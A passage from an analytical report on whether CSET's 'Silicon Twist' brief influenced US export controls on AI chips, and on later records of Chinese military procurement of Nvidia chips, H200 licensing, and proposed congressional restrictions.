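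BIS also relied on legal powers it already had, whereas CSET had asked Congress to authorise the new system and Commerce to use the list of emerging and foundational technologies. For the chipmaking equipment, BIS said it was avoiding the procedure for emerging technologies because the matter was urgent and that procedure would have required asking for public comments first.

The rule did not support open-source analysis, and export regulations are not the place to fund it. Allen complained that most of BIS's recent budget increase was for unrelated new tasks, such as regulating exports of small firearms, just as enforcing the chip rules became far harder.

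### Did CSET influence the decision?

The report came out early enough to have influenced the controls. CSET published it in June 2022, and in July Under Secretary Alan Estevez told Congress that BIS was reviewing its China policy. The letter to Nvidia followed in August and the full rule in October. Nikkei Asia cited the report's findings in its story on the Nvidia and AMD restrictions, according to CSET's *U.S. Tightens Chip Export Rules to China, Hitting Nvidia and AMD*. That citation shows the report helped journalists explain a decision officials had already made, but it doesn't show that the report influenced the decision. In July, FedScoop had sent the Commerce Department questions about the PLA's access to chips and got no reply.

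CSET also had unusually good connections in the White House. Jason Matheny, its founding director, joined the White House in 2021 to coordinate policy on technology and national security, and left in mid-2022, around the time the report came out. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, ran the technology directorate at the National Security Council. The council helped drive export control policy in those years, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). People in these posts could easily have read *Silicon Twist*, but they knew CSET's thinking on chips long before June 2022 and hardly needed the report to learn of it.

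Like CSET, BIS argued that military-civil fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". But BIS had already cited China's "widespread civil-military integration" when it expanded the military end-user rule in 2020, two years before *Silicon Twist*. The idea was common by 2022, and while BIS may have taken it from CSET, CSET may just as easily have taken it from the government.

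The timing also makes a direct effect less likely. Officials were reportedly pressing for chip controls by the spring of 2022, before CSET published the report. Other CSET researchers were making related proposals. Weinstein (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, spoke on 3 August at a panel about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and, according to CSET, proposed a new export control regime. If CSET did influence the policy, it would be hard to attribute that to this brief rather than to its other work.

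No official appears to have publicly credited *Silicon Twist*. Neither BIS's announcement nor the background section of the rule mentions it. Allen's analysis doesn't either, although it also argues that Washington cannot separate military from civilian buyers. Regulators seldom cite think tanks, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the report did not influence the controls. BIS's choice of examples is stronger evidence. BIS cited supercomputers that it believed China used in nuclear weapons work, and the chip designer Phytium, which it had listed in 2021. These examples came from its own earlier Entity List decisions, and none involved a military laboratory ordering a few GPUs from a local distributor.

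## What have later records shown about the Chinese military's access to US chips?

In April 2024 the US government blacklisted Sitonholy, one of the seven suppliers that CSET had identified. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024) states that the company had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods "in support of China's military modernization efforts". The listing came four years after Sitonholy won its contract with the Academy of Military Sciences and 22 months after *Silicon Twist* appeared. BIS's complaint was much the same as CSET's, but BIS did not name a particular purchase, so the listing does not confirm that the 2020 order went through.

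People with direct knowledge of the matter told the South China Morning Post that the listing had effectively ended Sitonholy's business as an Nvidia distributor. Some of Nvidia's weaker chips could probably still have gone from Taiwan to Sitonholy legally, because Sitonholy's entry, unlike the one for the chip designer Biren in the same rule, does not extend US regulations to more goods made abroad. But a large American company risks more by testing the limits of the rule than by dropping a reseller, so a listing can also stop legal trade.

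Sitonholy's customers could still get AI chips. The company was already distributing Huawei's Ascend 910B, which reached about 70 percent of the A100's performance in various tests, and the newspaper's sources expected Sitonholy to sell mostly Chinese chips from then on.

In a July 2026 review, The Wire China compared Nvidia's public list of more than 120 partner companies in China with procurement awards since 2022. At least 23 of the partners had won contracts from organisations on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, or buyers whose names the records concealed. The average contract was worth about $250,000. In 2024 one of these partners, Shanghai Pusai, which had 13 employees, won a contract of about $12,500 to supply a workstation to a unit under the Academy of Military Sciences, which had earlier bought from Sitonholy.

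These awards do not show that the buyers received Nvidia chips. In some tenders, buyers asked for Nvidia chips or for matching specifications, but a company that sells Nvidia products can win a contract for something else. Another partner, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military and university deals had included Nvidia products.

Turnover among suppliers is a bigger problem for blacklisting. CSET later collected 2,857 PLA award notices for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024, and found 1,560 different winners. Nearly four in five won only once in those two years. Of the 338 that won more than once, close to three-quarters reported no state ownership, and the vast majority of those firms were under no US sanctions. The awards cover all kinds of AI work, not just chips, but they give an idea of how long a blacklist would have to be. A listing seems to work well against a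 big distributor that could lose an Nvidia franchise, but it will usually come too late to stop a firm that wins only one contract.

### What military buyers asked for

Other researchers concentrated on what the PLA wanted to buy. In CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined PLA requests for proposal, a form of tender, to learn what the PLA hoped to do with AI. They found requests for targeting aids, data fusion and much else. Rescana's *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List* puts the number of requests at over 9,000. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, turned to requests for American chips and for AI models trained on them.

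The largest study of chip purchases is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, including procurement records, so it has a commercial interest in showing how much can be learned from such records. The Wire China also used WireScreen's database, so the two studies are not fully independent. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, looked instead at universities and research institutions.

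| Study | Period | What the records are | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2023–2024 | Awards | 2,857 AI-related notices, 1,560 winners |
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Requests | Over 9,000 notices |
| McFaul and Bresnick | 2023–2026 | Requests | "Hundreds" for US-designed AI hardware |
| WireScreen | 2019–2025 | Requests and awards, military and government | Over 3,800 records, over 540 naming a chip model, 374 companies |
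| The Wire China | 2022–July 2026 | Awards | 23 Nvidia partners |
| C4ADS | July 2025–January 2026 | Purchases by universities and research institutions | At least 56 restricted chips |

The Chinese military remained interested in American chips after the October 2022 controls. In WireScreen's data, the A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other model. The A800, Nvidia's slowed-down version for China, appears in 70, the newer H100 in 58, and the H800, its version for China, in 17.

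These are counts of records, not of illegal purchases. The collection begins in 2019 and includes requests from before the US government restricted the chips. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the year or so when that chip was legal to export. One purchase can also produce several records. Some buyers republished failed tenders in another form, so a chip shortage could increase the number of records. For the same reasons, comparing WireScreen's 540 records with the 24 that CSET found for 2020 does not measure growth.

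The newer requests include more detail about purpose than the 2020 notices did. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, using language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing wanted four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

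McFaul and Bresnick also describe an indirect route to US chips, which CSET's 2022 search for chip names could not have detected. PLA units are requesting commercial AI models, many of which Chinese companies trained on American chips. One request in August 2025 was for a system built on a DeepSeek model that would translate, extract information and analyse flight paths. Another was for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles. The chips may never leave a civilian data centre, so blacklisting military suppliers would not block this route.

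### Did the chips arrive?

The records behind WireScreen's study include cases in which suppliers agreed to deliver the chips, but they do not document final delivery, according to The New York Times. The study's title, which states that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, is therefore too strong. So is the statement its author, John Costello, made in the same article that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military.

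The newer awards are in one respect weaker evidence than the old ones that the military obtained the chips. A supplier who won a contract for Titan V chips in 2020 could simply buy them, but one who promised A100s in 2024 had to find chips that Nvidia could no longer legally send to China. Some suppliers failed, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute on the Entity List since 2019, had to relist bids that suppliers had not completed. Costello thinks the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and partly by using new intermediaries.

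By renting computing time, the Chinese military can use US chips without taking delivery of them. It sends its work to a commercial operator, which keeps the hardware. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier able to provide V100 or A100 chips. WireScreen also describes an award of about $2.8 million for rented GPU time.

Trade data used by C4ADS is better evidence than the tenders that restricted chips physically reached China, because it records shipments and not merely orders. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through third countries to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It does not trace them to military users. Its separate count of 56 chips, worth $1.7 million or about $30,000 each, comes from government records and covers universities and research institutions,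 most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. C4ADS thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher, since it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

Restricted chips reach China, and some have probably reached the PLA. But there is still no count of chips delivered to military units.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia disputes the importance of these records. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that the quantities in WireScreen's records were far smaller. He said China had millions more domestic chips than its armed forces needed, and that it would make no sense for them to depend on American technology. He also pointed out that the PLA specifically requests Huawei chips in procurement documents. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply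 can't rely" on American chips for security reasons.

Rizzo is right about the numbers. The largest contract WireScreen documents is for a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked computers, which the National University of Defense Technology awarded for about $55 million. Even with eight AI chips in every node, the cluster would have fewer than 3,800 chips. But a military can make use of far fewer than 100,000 chips, which is the scale of the world's biggest AI projects. If those 3,800 chips were A100s working at a third of their theoretical speed, they could train a model the size of GPT-3 in about nine days. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, which fits on two H100s, and the laboratory in the May 2025 request wanted sixteen.

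The claim about domestic supply is harder to judge. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) states that Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The New York Times cites a forecast of millions of Huawei chips, apparently including older models. Even the lower figure far exceeds the quantities in the PLA's requests, so the military could probably meet most of its direct needs with Chinese chips if it got priority. The shortage matters more for civilian companies that train large models, and Nvidia's reply does not address the PLA's use of those models.

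CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick largely agree with Nvidia about Huawei. They acknowledge that many requests require domestic technology and that they cannot tell from their documents how much the PLA uses American chips. But they respond that PLA units keep asking for Nvidia products. These requests are good evidence that the units prefer Nvidia products, but rather weaker evidence that they need them.

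It is also a change from 2020, when CSET's small sample contained no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. Chinese chips have improved greatly since then. The New York Times reports that the Jamestown Foundation, a policy group, found military contracts going to companies that promoted their use of Huawei's AI chips. CSET's 2021 description of "wholesale dependence" on American designs no longer fits the records.

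Nvidia told The Wire China that companies are free to join its partner network and that membership "does not mean they receive products from us". Ryan Fedasiuk, who advised the State Department on technology after his time at CSET, told the publication in 2026 that "Nvidia should be doing more due diligence" and that American companies must know where their products go. *Silicon Twist* had acknowledged that chip companies might not know. Fedasiuk's remarks did not address whether Washington should license sales of more powerful chips.

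### From tighter rules to licensed sales

The US government tightened the controls and then partly reversed them. In October 2023 BIS closed the gap that had allowed the A800, and Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, such as the H20. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more advanced chip to "approved customers" in China (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). This was the H200, which Washington had controlled since 2023. According to *Trump greenlights H200 AI chip sales to China with 25% revenue cut* (Çıtak, 2026), the government would take 25 percent of the revenue, up from 15 percent on less advanced chips.

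BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. Among other conditions, the rule requires Chinese buyers to have compliance and screening procedures. This resembles the version of CSET's 2022 proposal in which governments would screen end users.

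Later records show that it is again difficult to separate civilian from military customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records that a House committee released in November. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* reports that at least seven universities with military ties sought H200s, including two blacklisted on the US Entity List.

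Few H200 chips reached China at first despite US approval, partly because Beijing was blocking imports. In July 2026 a US commerce official said only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Those sales were worth about 1,400 times the university purchases that C4ADS counted over roughly six months. If the PLA benefits from models that civilian companies train, licensed sales on this scale could matter more than all the small military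 orders.

Congress may now set limits of its own. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
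- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

None of the three had become law by 4 December, and the US government still allowed H200 sales case by case. The small, older chips in CSET's 2020 records would probably remain outside all of these rules. However, location tracking could provide evidence of where advanced chips end up, which procurement notices cannot do.
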